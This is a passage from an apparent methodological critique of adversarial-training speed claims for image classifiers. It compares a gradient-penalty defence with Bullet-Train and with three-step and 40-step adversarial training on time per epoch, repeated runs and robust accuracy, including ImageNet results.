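Training on 30% of the images gives the larger speed-up, but Bullet-Train cuts training time by more than half while losing about one point of robust accuracy. A defence that takes 200 seconds per epoch and reaches 45% robust accuracy would compare well with full adversarial training but poorly with Bullet-Train.

Johnson and Rim make the opposite mistake by comparing their penalty with a slower baseline than necessary. They report that their method is 8.7 times faster than 40-step adversarial training and matches it for changes up to 1.2% of the image's length. At that budget, the penalised network had 99.20% accuracy, compared with 99.16% for 40-step training and 99.17% for three-step training. Three steps are therefore enough, and they take 13.4 seconds per epoch by Johnson and Rim's formula, against 12.7 for the penalty, so the penalty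 saves about 5% at equal robustness. An undefended network had 99.10% accuracy and took 5.4 seconds per epoch.

Time per epoch also leaves out repeated runs. Johnson and Rim trained from 25 random starts, for up to 70 epochs each, and kept the best. At 12.7 seconds per epoch, one run takes at most 15 minutes, but all 25 can take about six hours.

On ImageNet, training with the gradient penalty took 63% as long as three-step adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was nearly as high at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but 4.5 points lower at 4/255. A fair comparison of training times at 4/255 would shorten adversarial training until its robust accuracy also fell to about 52%. No reported setting of the penalty reached 56%, so its training time at that accuracy is unknown.
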